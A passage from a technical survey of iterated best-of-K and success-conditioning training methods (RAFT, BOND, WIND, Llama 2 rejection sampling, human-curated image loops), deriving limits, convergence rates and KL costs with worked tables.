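ReST requires a list of thresholds and a rule for moving from one to the next, whereas keeping the best of K answers to each prompt requires only a choice of K. The standard for keeping an answer then rises automatically as the model improves. In the idealized case, three rounds of best-of-4 produce the same model as one round of best-of-64, but real training has fallen well short of that.

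### RAFT

RAFT, short for "reward-ranked fine-tuning," applies the best-of-K filter to a new batch of prompts in each round and fine-tunes the current model on the answers it keeps. Dong and colleagues stop when the average reward levels off. They say they want a model that always gives the highest-reward answer to every prompt. Nobody can search all possible answers, so RAFT uses the best of K samples instead, and the samples get better each round as the model improves.

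These methods use several rounds rather than one round with a huge K because the benefit of adding samples shrinks quickly as K grows. If rewards lie in a range of width B, the best of K answers scores on average at most B · √(ln K / 2) more than a single answer. Going from K = 8 to K = 64 takes eight times as many samples but raises this limit by only 41%.

The RAFT paper favors ranking because the reward's scale doesn't affect it, and suggests that ranking also resists noise. The paper tests this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every reward and running RAFT with K = 32. The true reward rose much as it did without noise, while PPO learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward.

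A simple calculation supports the result for RAFT. If the true rewards of the answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the noise, picking the best of 32 noisy scores raises the true reward by 1.46 on average, compared with 2.07 without noise. That is still slightly more than best-of-8 achieves with perfect scores. But the experiment compared RAFT only with PPO, so it doesn't show that ranking handles noise better than a fixed threshold.

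### From best-of-4 to best-of-64

Let F(r) be the share of the starting model's answers that score r or less. The best of K independent answers scores r or less only if all K of them do. After one round with an exact fit, the share is therefore F(r)^K. Round two raises this to the power K again, which gives F(r)^(K²), and after t rounds the share is

F_t(r) = F(r)^(K^t).

Repeating best-of-K for t rounds gives the same result as drawing K^t answers from π₀ and keeping the best. Similarly, if 64 answers compete in a knockout tournament in groups of four, the winner after three rounds is the best of all 64. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this identity. The identity also explains why repetition saves so many samples. Three rounds of best-of-4 give the same result as best-of-64, but take 12 draws per kept answer instead of 64.

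The KL divergence follows from the same formula. Write N for K^t and u for the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. If rewards are continuous, so that no two answers tie, the loop makes y more likely by a factor of N · u^(N−1). The average of ln u over the new model's answers is −1/N, so

KL(π_t ‖ π₀) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the formula gives an upper bound when answers can tie.

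The table compares best-of-4 with a top-quarter filter when the starting model's rewards follow a standard normal distribution.

| Round | Best-of-4: same as | Mean reward | KL from π₀ | Top quarter: mean reward | KL from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.97 | 2.77 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.51 | 4.16 |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 2.83 | 4.55 | 2.97 | 5.55 |

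In round one, 6% of the best-of-4 winners still score below the starting model's median, while the top-quarter filter removes all answers below that median. The difference soon stops mattering, because from round two on both filters move the model by about ln 4 nats per round, and best-of-4 never falls more than 1 nat behind.

The quantilizer cost bound is the same for both filters. Each round of best-of-4 makes any answer at most four times as likely, so after three rounds the expected hidden cost is at most 64 times the starting model's.

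With a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-K returns a failure only if all K answers fail. If the starting model passes with probability p, its success rate after t rounds is

1 − (1 − p)^(K^t).

For p = 0.05 and K = 4, this gives 0.19, 0.56 and 0.96 in the first three rounds. In round four, failures almost disappear, and the model settles at the success-conditioned distribution.

### RAFT on LLaMA-7B

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it on replies that people had preferred in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations. Each round of RAFT then used 2,048 prompts, and a separate reward model scored the answers.

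The table shows results on 4,608 test prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the human-preferred replies, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of two-word sequences in the model's answers that are distinct, a rough measure of diversity.

| K | Sampling temperature | Average reward | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RAFT | – | 0.772 | 3.781 | 25.0% |
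| 8 | 0.7 | 2.198 | 3.921 | 23.0% |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.180 | 3.953 | 23.7% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 26.3% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.251 | 3.953 | 23.9% |
| 32 | 0.85 | 2.329 | 3.953 | 24.5% |
| 32 | 1.0 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 25.8% |

Every run ended with a higher average reward than the human-preferred replies in the dataset, which averaged 1.873. At a temperature of 0.85, a larger K gave a higher reward with no loss of diversity. People compared the K = 32 and K = 8 models on 100 prompts. They preferred the K = 32 model on 40 and the K = 8 model on 24, and judged the other 36 ties. Adding a KL penalty lowered the final reward and had little effect on perplexity or diversity.

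The sampling temperature affected diversity more than K did. Sampling at 0.7 or 0.85 left the model less diverse than before RAFT, while sampling at 1.0 left it slightly more diverse. This fits the expectation that a temperature below 1 sharpens the model a little more each round.

### Why the reward leveled off

At a temperature of 1.0, the reward stopped rising after about 15 to 18 rounds with K = 8 and 10 to 12 rounds with K = 16 or 32. A run counted as finished once the reward had stayed near the same level for three rounds in a row.

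In the idealized case, 15 rounds of best-of-8 would equal choosing the best of 8¹⁵ (about 35 trillion) answers. If the rewards for a prompt were normally distributed, a 16th round would still add more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Diminishing returns alone would therefore not cause a plateau so early, unless the model was already close to a ceiling on the reward.

The actual runs fell far short of the idealized result. At a temperature of 0.85, the best of eight answers from the starting model had an average reward of 2.91. An exact fit would have brought the model to about that level in round one, but the finished model scored only 2.18. Part of the gap may come from the test, which used new prompts and a temperature of 0.7. Even so, the model seems to have gained only part of the improvement in reward that filtering produced.

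One likely reason is that the model trains on a single winning answer for each of 2,048 prompts and has to generalize to prompts outside the batch. If each round improves some answers and worsens others by about as much, the average reward stays level even though the filter still selects better answers.

Loss of variety could produce the same plateau. Suppose the developer refits a normal curve to the winners each round, as in the cross-entropy method. Each round of best-of-8 raises the mean by 1.42 standard deviations but shrinks the standard deviation to 61% of its previous value. The total gain therefore can't exceed about 3.7 initial standard deviations, however many rounds the developer runs.

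The diversity figures cannot show whether this happened, because they pool answers to thousands of prompts. A model that always gave the same answer to each prompt could still use many different word pairs overall. A better test would compare the model's average reward with its best-of-K reward at the plateau. A wide gap would mean the filter still found better answers but fine-tuning did not teach the model to produce them, while a narrow gap would mean the answers had become too similar for selection to help.

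Another of the team's experiments shows that a model trained on its own samples can improve less than it would with better ones. GPT-Neo-2.7B started at a reward of −1.23. Training on its own best answers raised its reward to 0.21, while training on the best answers from the larger LLaMA-7B raised it to 0.74.

### Llama 2

Meta used best-of-K selection to train the chat version of Llama 2, a family of openly released language models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For each one, the team sampled K answers per prompt from the most recent model, scored them with the best reward model available at the time, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The first four versions used only this method, and the fifth added PPO afterward. The team sampled answers only from the largest model, which has 70 billion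 parameters, and trained the smaller models on the answers selected from it.

The reward model changed between versions because the team kept collecting human preferences, including preferences about the newest model's answers. Best-of-K selection, unlike a fixed threshold, needed no adjustment when the reward model changed.

Up to the third version, the team trained each version only on answers from the previous one. The models improved overall but lost some abilities. RLHF-V3, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. The team then also trained on the best answers from all earlier versions. It reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

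The idealized case assumes an exact fit, so it leaves out this kind of forgetting. In practice, fine-tuning may weaken an ability that has little effect on the reward model's score. If the next round samples only from the weakened model, its training set will contain fewer examples of that ability, and the ability can weaken further. Adding winning answers from earlier rounds to the training set restores the missing examples.

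They also slow the rise in reward. In the normal example, the winners from round three of best-of-4 have a mean reward of 2.34, while an equal mix of winners from all three rounds has a mean of 1.71. The reward would still keep rising, because each new set of winners scores higher on average than the model that produced it.

Llama 2 also reports that the best sampling temperature changed during training. For the models trained with human feedback, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 for samples of 10 to 100 answers. This suggests that their answers at a temperature of 1 had become too similar for best-of-K selection to work best.

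### BOND and the moving anchor

A company can also use best-of-N selection after training, by generating N answers to each user's request and returning the best one. This improves quality but takes N times as much compute per request. BOND (Best-of-N Distillation) trains a model to match that quality with a single answer.

RAFT does this by training on the winners. Sessa and colleagues add a second way, based on reinforcement learning. The best-of-N distribution also gives the best trade-off between the reward ln u and the KL divergence from π₀, when the KL penalty has a weight of 1/(N − 1). Here u is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises this reward as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th, so the model gains most from avoiding bad answers.

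In a summarization test with N = 8, training on the winners alone raised the reward percentile less than an equal mix of the two methods did. The mix also brought the model close to the best-of-8 distribution, measured by the KL divergence in both directions. RAFT's reliance on supervised training may therefore partly explain why its runs fell short.

With a fixed N, BOND has a fixed target even though it ranks answers, because ranking moves the target only if the comparison group changes. BOND compares answers with the starting model's, so an answer at the 90th percentile of that model's rewards stays there however much the trained model improves.

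Iterative BOND changes the comparison group by updating an anchor, a copy of the model that supplies the answers for comparison. The anchor starts as π₀. The developer trains the model toward the anchor's best-of-n distribution, replaces the anchor with the trained model, and repeats. With n = 2, if every round fit its target exactly, successive anchors would match the best-of-2, best-of-4 and best-of-8 distributions of π₀, and so on.

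This spares the developer from choosing N in advance, which is hard because too small an N limits improvement and too large an N can lead the model to exploit errors in the reward model. A large N also requires many samples per prompt, and it magnifies errors in the estimated percentiles because the formula raises those percentiles to the power N − 1.

Sessa and colleagues compared the two versions on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They started with a summarization model and used a reward model that checks whether a summary follows from the article. One set of runs kept π₀ as the anchor and used N = 4, 8 or 16. The other used n = 2 or 4 and replaced the anchor every 1,000 training steps.

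With a fixed anchor, the reward leveled off, sooner for smaller N. With a moving anchor, it kept rising throughout the run, faster for n = 4 than for n = 2. Both versions reached about the same reward percentile at a given KL divergence, so the moving anchor took the model farther along the same curve of reward against KL divergence, as the idealized case predicts.

This comparison comes close to directly testing a fixed target against a moving one, because the runs shared a task, a reward and a training method. However, it covers only one small task, and the fixed target was a best-of-N distribution rather than a reward threshold.

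For larger models, the team developed J-BOND, which needs only three samples per prompt, one from the model in training and two from the anchor. The model trains on the better of the two anchor answers. The model's own answer receives a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor answers and 0 otherwise. The value −ln 16 gives a median answer the correct average reward, which is the logarithm of its percentile, ln(1/2). A median answer scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, and a quarter of −ln 16 is ln(1/2).

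J-BOND also moves the anchor a little at every step instead of replacing it at intervals:

new anchor weights = (1 − η) · (old anchor weights) + η · (current model weights).

On Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, η = 0.02 gave the same reward as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, but with a much smaller KL divergence from π₀. The reward rose throughout training, and the KL divergence grew linearly. The KL divergence also grows linearly in idealized repeated best-of-2, where each round after the first few adds about ln 2 nats. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

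### Where repeated best-of-K ends

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, worked out the limit of repeated best-of-K selection. Let m be the total probability that the starting model gives to the answers with the highest reward. If the starting model gives every possible answer some probability, the loop converges to

π_∞(y) = π₀(y) / m if y has the highest reward, and 0 otherwise.

This is the success-conditioned distribution with the threshold set at the highest possible reward. If a prompt has one best answer, the limit matches RAFT's stated target. If several answers tie for best, the loop keeps them all in their original proportions.

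Yang and colleagues confirmed the limit in a small simulation with 20 prompts and 100 equally likely answers to each. Under exact best-of-4 selection in such a setting, the probability of the best answer would rise from 1% to 47% after three rounds, 92% after four and more than 99.99% after five.

They also studied a version that mixes the starting model back in every round. A simple form of the mixture is

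log π_{t+1}(y) = α · log(best-of-K of π_t)(y) + (1 − α) · log π₀(y) + constant.

For continuous rewards, one can follow this loop with a single number. If the current model is equivalent to best-of-N sampling from π₀, the next is equivalent to best-of-N′, where

N′ = α · K · N + 1 − α.

N need not be a whole number here. For K = 4 and α = 0.2, N goes from 1 to 1.6, 2.08 and 2.46 and eventually settles at 4, where the model is the same as after one ordinary round of best-of-4. For α = 0.5, N goes from 1 to 2.5, 5.5 and 11.5 and keeps growing, though more slowly than in the unmixed loop, where it goes to 4, 16 and 64.

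The starting model's weight must therefore be more than 1 − 1/K (75% for K = 4) to stop the climb. A smaller weight only slows it.

Yang and colleagues use this theory to build WIND, a method that needs less computation and aims for nearly the same limit. In the mixed version, the limit depends on the logarithm of each answer's win rate, its chance of scoring at least as well as another answer from the same model. WIND replaces this logarithm with the win rate itself, which a developer can estimate without bias from two answers per prompt.

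The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, using a separate model to compare answers. WIND's average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades, rose from 7.99 to 8.06 and then 8.20, while the score of a J-BOND variant fell from 7.86 to 7.85 and then 7.78. The convergence result concerns the ranking used in training, not MT-Bench scores, so the variant's decline doesn't contradict it.

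### Later work

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline in which Llama-3.1-8B rated its own answers and trained on the highest-rated ones for four rounds. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by another model, was 8.7% before this training and 9.0%, 9.6%, 8.8% and 6.6% after successive rounds. The team attributes the decline to overfitting. The scorer also changed along with the model, so each round ranked answers somewhat differently, whereas the idealized case assumes a fixed ranking.

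A related method did better by also using the worst answers. It trained the model to prefer its highest-rated answer to its lowest-rated one, and the win rate reached 19.9% after four rounds. But as training went on, the two answers grew more alike and the difference in quality between them shrank by a factor of nine, so here too, ranking the model's own samples provided less and less training signal.

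Wang and colleagues responded by using rejected answers from the initial model when those scored lower. They also trained the model briefly ahead and used the resulting model's answers as preferred examples when those scored higher. Together, these changes raised the win rate to 27.9% in two rounds with about the same amount of computation. Unlike BOND, which moves its whole comparison group forward, this method draws on the initial model for bad examples to preserve their contrast with the good ones.

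Dai and Du describe a different approach, in which the developer keeps using best-of-N selection after training and trains the model for it. The model then needs to give at least one good answer out of N, so with a pass-or-fail reward, the developer trains it to raise pass@N.

This concentrates training on problems the model rarely solves. For N = 16, raising a problem's success rate from 5% to 6% increases pass@16 by about 7 percentage points, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds almost nothing. On problems the model already solves often, training therefore does little to make its less common solutions rarer.

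## Filters that pass samples by chance: noisy checkers, luck and human picks

Best-of-K selection keeps changing the model because each round compares answers with better alternatives. A fixed filter can also do this if the same output sometimes passes and sometimes fails. For example, a checker may time out on some runs, an agent may depend on a server that does not always respond, and a person may choose a different image on another day.

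### Repeated weighting

Let s(y) be the probability that output y passes, with a new independent draw at every check. With unlimited samples and an exact fit, one round multiplies the probability of y by s(y) and rescales the results to sum to one. The next round does the same to the new model, so after t rounds

π_t(y) = π₀(y) · s(y)^t / Z_t,

where Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SIFR*, derive the same formula for image generators that weight each sample by its reward. Keeping a sample with probability s(y) has the same average effect as giving it a weight of s(y).

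If output a has a higher chance of passing, s(a), than output b, the model's probability of producing a relative to b grows by a factor of s(a)/s(b) every round. The model approaches the original model π₀ restricted to the outputs most likely to pass, in their original proportions. Three rounds have the same effect as one round that keeps only outputs that pass three independent checks.

With a deterministic filter, s(y) is always 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it, so that loop finishes after one round.

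Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and a checker passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The checker might make new errors each time or repeat the same errors on the same answers. The table gives the share of correct answers in each case.

| Round | New errors each time | Same errors each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 70.4% |

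If a checker makes new errors each round, they average out, because a wrong answer has to pass by chance every time to survive. But if the checker repeats its errors on the same answers, the wrong answers that pass the first round also pass every later one. The proportions of the passing outputs then stop changing, and the model is wrong 30% of the time even though all its outputs pass. A developer can tell the two kinds of error apart by scoring the same answers twice.

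The two kinds can also occur together, and then the loop may do worse with more rounds. Suppose correct answers pass 95% of the time, but one wrong answer always passes. Even if correct answers start out 20 times as common, the wrong answer overtakes them in round 59.

Noise in a graded reward has a similar effect on a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 1.0 and the scorer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, outputs with true rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 pass 50%, 84%, 98% and 99.9% of the time. Over ten rounds, the ratio of outputs with a true reward of 2 to those with a true reward of 1 grows by a factor of 182. The same ratio grows by a factor of only 4.5 for rewards of 3 and 2, and 1.2 for rewards of 4 and 3. The loop therefore raises the model's rewards to a safe margin above the threshold, after which they improve very slowly.

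### Success that depends on luck

Chance can also enter after the model has made its choice. In Russo's example, one slot-machine arm succeeds 49.5% of the time and another succeeds 50.5% of the time. The agent starts by choosing each arm equally often, then repeatedly trains on its successful choices.

| Rounds | Chooses the better arm | Success rate | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
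| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 50.005% | 1% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 50.05% | 10% |
| 50 | 73.1% | 50.23% | 46% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 50.38% | 76% |
| 230 | 99.0% | 50.49% | 98% |

Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes ln 99 / ln(0.505/0.495) rounds, or about 230. Russo points out that an agent with enough data could instead estimate both success rates and choose the better arm from then on.

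Russo explains the small steps by proving that success conditioning solves a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods maximize improvement within a limited distance of the current model, where a simple estimate of the improvement remains reliable. In success conditioning, the estimate is the gain from changing each choice while later choices still follow the starting model. The distance is the χ² divergence from the starting model, averaged over the situations that successful attempts pass through.

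The developer sets this limit in methods such as PPO, but in success conditioning it equals the action-influence, so the data determine it. For a single choice, the action-influence is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the success rates to their mean. For the two arms, it is (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001, which is also the relative gain in the success rate from round one. With a deterministic filter and a starting success rate of 50%, it would be 1.

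The χ² divergence also penalizes large increases in rare actions more than KL(π ‖ π₀) does. With a limit of 1 on either measure, an action with a starting probability of one in 10,000 could rise to about 1% under χ² and about 16% under KL. Dropping a common action adds comparatively little to the χ² divergence, so a model can stay within the limit and still settle on one action that was already common.

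Russo suggests using the χ² divergence to estimate the gain from a round. A developer can compute it by querying the old and new models on the successful attempts already in the training set, without new samples or scores. If the divergence is close to zero, the round achieved almost nothing. Russo leaves open how well this works in large training runs, where the fit is inexact.

### Why text with a deterministic checker is different

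The slow progress in the arm example is consistent with the one-round result for text. Suppose a language model begins half its answers with one word and half with another, and a deterministic checker passes 49.5% of the answers that begin with the first word and 50.5% of those that begin with the second. Success conditioning then changes the probabilities of the two opening words to 49.5% and 50.5%, exactly as it does for the two arms.

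It also changes every later word, so both openings now lead only to passing answers, which raises the success rate from 50% to 100% in one round. An agent that has pulled an arm has no later choices to improve, so half of its failures would still be failures whichever arm it had chosen.

When chance affects the outcome, successful attempts are also a biased sample of the situations the model will face. Russo notes that training can copy the actions in lucky attempts but can't reproduce the luck. Suppose a server responds half the time, and an attempt fails whenever the server doesn't respond. Every attempt in the training set then contains a response, but the trained model will still get one only half the time.

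This can make errors in fine-tuning more harmful. Russo proves that an inexact fit changes the success rate by at most √(M · Δ/2), where Δ is the excess training loss in nats. M is the largest ratio between how often successful attempts reach a situation and how often the exactly trained model does. For text, M is 1, so a Δ of 0.01 can change the success rate by at most 7 percentage points. In the server example, M is 2, so the same Δ can change it by at most 10 points.

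### How fast repeated success conditioning converges

The limit that Brun and Sun established in October 2026, the best expected reward available from the starting model's actions, holds for rewards of any size as well as pass-or-fail outcomes. In situation s, one round changes the probability of action a to

π_{t+1}(a | s) = π_t(a | s) · Q_t(s, a) / V_t(s),

where Q_t is the expected total reward after taking that action and V_t is its average over the model's actions. If the task has only one step, Q never changes, and this gives the repeated-weighting formula. In longer tasks, Q rises between rounds because the model also improves its later choices.

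The theorem requires the starting model to have a positive expected reward in every situation. If the starting model never gets a reward in some situation, it has no successful attempts to learn from there. Brun and Sun credit Štrupl and colleagues with an earlier proof of convergence under stronger assumptions, including that every action earns some reward.

For a task with one step, the bound depends on two quantities. D is the starting probability of the best actions, and E is the ratio of the highest expected reward to the second-highest. The loop comes within ε of the best expected reward after at most

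min{ ln((1 − D)/(D · ε)) / ln E, ln(1/D) / ε }

rounds. In the example with two arms, choosing the better one 99% of the time corresponds to ε = 0.0001. The two expressions give 461 and 6,932 rounds, so the better bound is twice the 230 rounds the loop actually needs. The other expression is useful when the two best actions are so close that ln E is almost zero.

For tasks with many steps, Brun and Sun assume discounting, in which a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The bound on the number of rounds is then proportional to 1/ε^p. With γ = 0.9 and a best action worth at least 0.5 in every situation, p is about 98, so the guarantee for ε = 0.1 requires more than 10⁹⁷ rounds. The proof therefore shows where the loop ends, but gives no useful estimate of how long it takes to get there. Brun and Sun note that the bounds describe the worst case and that the loop may converge much faster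 on typical problems.

They also see advantages in slow convergence. The model's behavior does not change suddenly, and the model keeps giving every supported action some probability, so a developer can keep estimating each action's value from new samples.

But with finite samples, slow convergence gives genetic drift more time to act. If each round trains on M successful pulls, selection in the two-arm example moves the better arm's initial share by half a percentage point, while random variation moves it by about 7 points when M = 50. Under a standard approximation from population genetics, the chance of eventually settling on the better arm is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.02M)), which is 73% for M = 50 and more than 99% for M = 250. Russo raises the same concern in general terms, since success conditioning includes no forced exploration to bring back a lost action.

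### Thresholds on variable returns

Many tasks give a graded return instead of a pass or fail. For returns between 0 and 1, Russo describes a conversion that counts an attempt as a success with probability equal to its return. The success rate then equals the average return, so improving one improves the other. In practice, developers more often count an attempt as a success if its return is above a threshold.

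Russo compares the two rules in an example with 100 arms. Ninety-nine "moderate" arms have an average return of 0.5, but their returns vary widely and are often close to 0 or 1. One special arm has an average return of 0.9, and its returns are usually close to that. The agent starts by choosing all the arms equally often. Russo finds that moderately high thresholds improve the average return much more than the faithful rule does, while very high ones reduce it.

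The next table uses a simplified version in which all the moderate arms have the same distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5). The special arm's distribution is Beta(18, 2), as in Russo's example. The average return starts at 0.504.

| An attempt passes | Special arm | Moderate arm | Average return after round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With probability equal to its return | 90% | 50% | 0.507 | 0.564 |
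| If its return is above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 0.512 | 0.798 |
| If its return is above 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 0.507 | 0.551 |
| If its return is above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.501 | 0.500 |

A threshold of 0.8 works well because the special arm reliably exceeds it and the moderate arms usually don't. At a threshold of 0.99, the special arm almost never passes, whereas a moderate arm passes about once in 16 tries. The loop therefore shifts from the best arm to arms that occasionally give an extreme return. In Russo's original version, the moderate arms differ in how much their returns vary, so repeated rounds at a very high threshold would favor the most volatile of them.

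In Russo's formula for this trade-off, the gain from thresholding divided by the gain from the faithful rule equals a correlation times the square root of the ratio of their action-influences. The correlation measures whether the actions that pass the threshold more often also have higher average returns. A higher threshold can increase the action-influence, but at some point the correlation becomes negative.

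The strictness of a top-fraction filter matters for the same reason. In the simplified example, a top-20% filter starts with a cut-off of about 0.90, which rises to about 0.96 as the special arm takes over. The special arm passes more often throughout, so the loop ends with an average return of 0.9. A top-1% filter starts with a cut-off above 0.999 and removes the special arm almost immediately, which leaves an average return of 0.5.

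Once only the special arm remains, the top-20% filter still discards four-fifths of the attempts, but the model stops changing because the kept and discarded attempts come from the same action and differ only in luck. When outcomes depend on chance, training with a rank-based filter can therefore reach a fixed point while the samples still differ in reward.

### People choosing among K images

Human choices combine ranking with chance. An image generator may offer four versions of a picture, and the user picks one to enlarge. Ferbach and colleagues point out that such picks end up in public datasets, including JourneyDB, which contains enlarged images from the generator Midjourney. A company that trains its next model on such a dataset is applying a rank-based filter, with users ranking the images.

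Ferbach and colleagues assume that the user picks image i from K candidates with probability

e^(r(y_i)) / ( e^(r(y_1)) + … + e^(r(y_K)) ).

Better images are more likely to win, but any image can. One round then changes the model to

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · H_t(y),

where H_t(y) is K times the average chance that y wins against K − 1 random rivals from the current model. H_t(y) is always less than K, so a smaller K limits how much one round can change the model.

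The table tracks the share of good images from a model that makes only good and ordinary ones. Users pick a good image over an ordinary one 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3.

| Round | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K | Best-of-4 without chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14.5% | 18.6% | 25% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 32.3% | 50% | 81.5% |
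| 3 | 28.9% | 50.9% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 39.2% | 70.2% | 90% | nearly 100% |

As K grows, H_t(y) approaches e^(r(y)) divided by the average of e^r under the current model. In this limit, each round weights every image by e^r, as a noisy fixed filter would if it passed images with probability proportional to e^r. People's relative choices and this noisy filter therefore produce the same sequence of models.

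After t rounds, the total weight is e^(t · r). Ferbach and colleagues show that the resulting distribution is the solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Each new round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty that keeps the model close to π₀, even though nobody fits a reward model or chooses a penalty.

They also prove that the model improves more when its images vary more in quality. If r* is the highest reward the starting model can produce, one round raises the average of e^r by at least

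((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*).

In the example with K = 4, this bound guarantees that the average of e^r rises by at least 0.09 in round one, and it actually rises by 0.17. The bound doesn't cover r itself, but the average of r also rises because better images always win more often.

The average of e^r can't exceed e^(r*), so its increases have a finite sum. The variance must therefore shrink to zero. If the starting model gives images with reward r* a positive probability, the loop approaches π₀ restricted to those images. Exact best-of-K selection has the same limit, so chance in the users' picks slows the loop but doesn't change its limit.

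Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. They trained an image generator on its 50,000 training images. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 new images, and simulated users chose 2,500 of them for retraining. An image classifier with 92% accuracy supplied the rewards.

In one experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's estimated probability that the image showed an airplane. The generator gradually came to make almost only airplanes. With this reward, if one image has an estimated probability of 1 and the other has 0, the simulated pick is the first image 99.3% of the time, so chance played little part in such comparisons.

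Another experiment used the classifier's confidence in its top prediction as the reward. This reward didn't target any particular class, but the classes became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. The average reward rose throughout. When the team mixed real photographs into every round, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward leveled off.

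### Users with different tastes

Real users don't share one reward function. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add a random adjustment ε to the reward of each image to represent differences between users and changes in one user's mood. What matters is then the taste-averaged utility,

Q(y) = e^(r(y)) · average of e^ε.

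They prove that the loop approaches π₀ restricted to the images with the highest Q, if the starting model gives these images a positive probability. For a finite K, the proof requires the adjustment to have the same distribution for every image. For an unlimited K, the proof allows some images to divide opinion more than others.

An average can favor an image that most people like less than another. Suppose every user gives image A a weight of 2, while a tenth of users give image B a weight of 15 and the rest give it 1. B has the higher average, 2.4, so for a very large K the model would eventually produce only B, although nine in ten users prefer A.

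This result depends on Zhao and colleagues drawing a separate adjustment for each candidate, rather than giving each user a consistent taste across all the candidates. If each user in the example had a consistent taste and chose from a very large set, the loop would settle at about 6% B and 94% A. When B is rare, its few fans choose it often enough to make it more common, and when it is common, the majority's choices make it rarer. Consistent differences between users can therefore preserve variety that would disappear under the averaged model.

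Zhao and colleagues also prove that arbitrarily small changes in reward can completely change the limit if some images are almost as good as the best. For example, if two images have rewards of 1.000 and 0.999, the limit contains only the first, but raising the second image's reward by 0.002 leaves only the second. A deterministic fixed threshold is much less sensitive, because such a change affects only outputs with rewards within 0.002 of the threshold.

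A small change in reward has only a small effect over a few rounds, and a large practical effect may take a long time to appear. With a very large K and a reward difference of 0.001, two images that start out equally common need about 4,600 rounds to reach a ratio of 99 to 1. Zhao and colleagues show that mixing enough data from a fixed source into every round removes the instability in the limit as well.

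### Collapse in image generators

Developers also run long reward-based training loops on image generators, usually with a scoring model in place of live users. Liao and colleagues study flow models, which turn random noise into images by learning which direction to move each pixel value at every step. The simplest method trains the model on its own images and multiplies the training loss for each image y by its reward r(y). If the model fits the weighted images exactly in every round, t rounds multiply an image's original probability by r(y)^t.

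Liao and colleagues found that this kind of training collapses in practice. They trained the 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, which predicts which images people will prefer. In one test, they calculated each image's advantage as GRPO does, gave images with a negative advantage a weight of zero, and weighted the rest by their advantage. Training collapsed both with and without a penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model.

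The formula explains only part of the breakdown. It predicts that the images become less varied while their average reward rises, so other causes, such as imperfect fitting, may have contributed. The zero-weight rule also compares images with the current average, so it is closer to a rank-based filter than to a fixed weighting by reward.

The paper's own method, SIFR (Stable Signed Flow Reinforcement), keeps the negative weights, so the model also learns to avoid below-average images. Negative weights alone made training unstable, because the model can reduce its loss indefinitely by moving further from a bad image. SIFR therefore limits how far the model can move from an average of its recent versions and adjusts a penalty to enforce the limit. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised PickScore from 21.78 to 24.47 in 500 rounds, while two competing methods reached 23.26 and 23.56.

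SIFR still resembles repeated weighting. If the reference model fits its own images exactly, the ideal solution to one round multiplies each image's probability by 1 + A/λ, where A is the image's advantage. With λ = 10, an image two standard deviations above average becomes 20% more likely, and one equally far below becomes 20% less likely. This limits the change in each round but not the total change from the starting model, because SIFR recalculates the advantages every round and its reference model follows the trained one. On a 64-billion-parameter generator, the reward was still rising late in a 2,000-round run, after the competing methods had leveled off.

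## When the reward is a flawed measure

A learned reward only approximates what the developer wants, so it misjudges some outputs. A top-fraction filter selects for these errors in every round, while a fixed threshold, in the idealized case, selects for them only once. However, a badly placed threshold can do as much harm in that one selection as repeated selection does.

### One worthless output in a thousand

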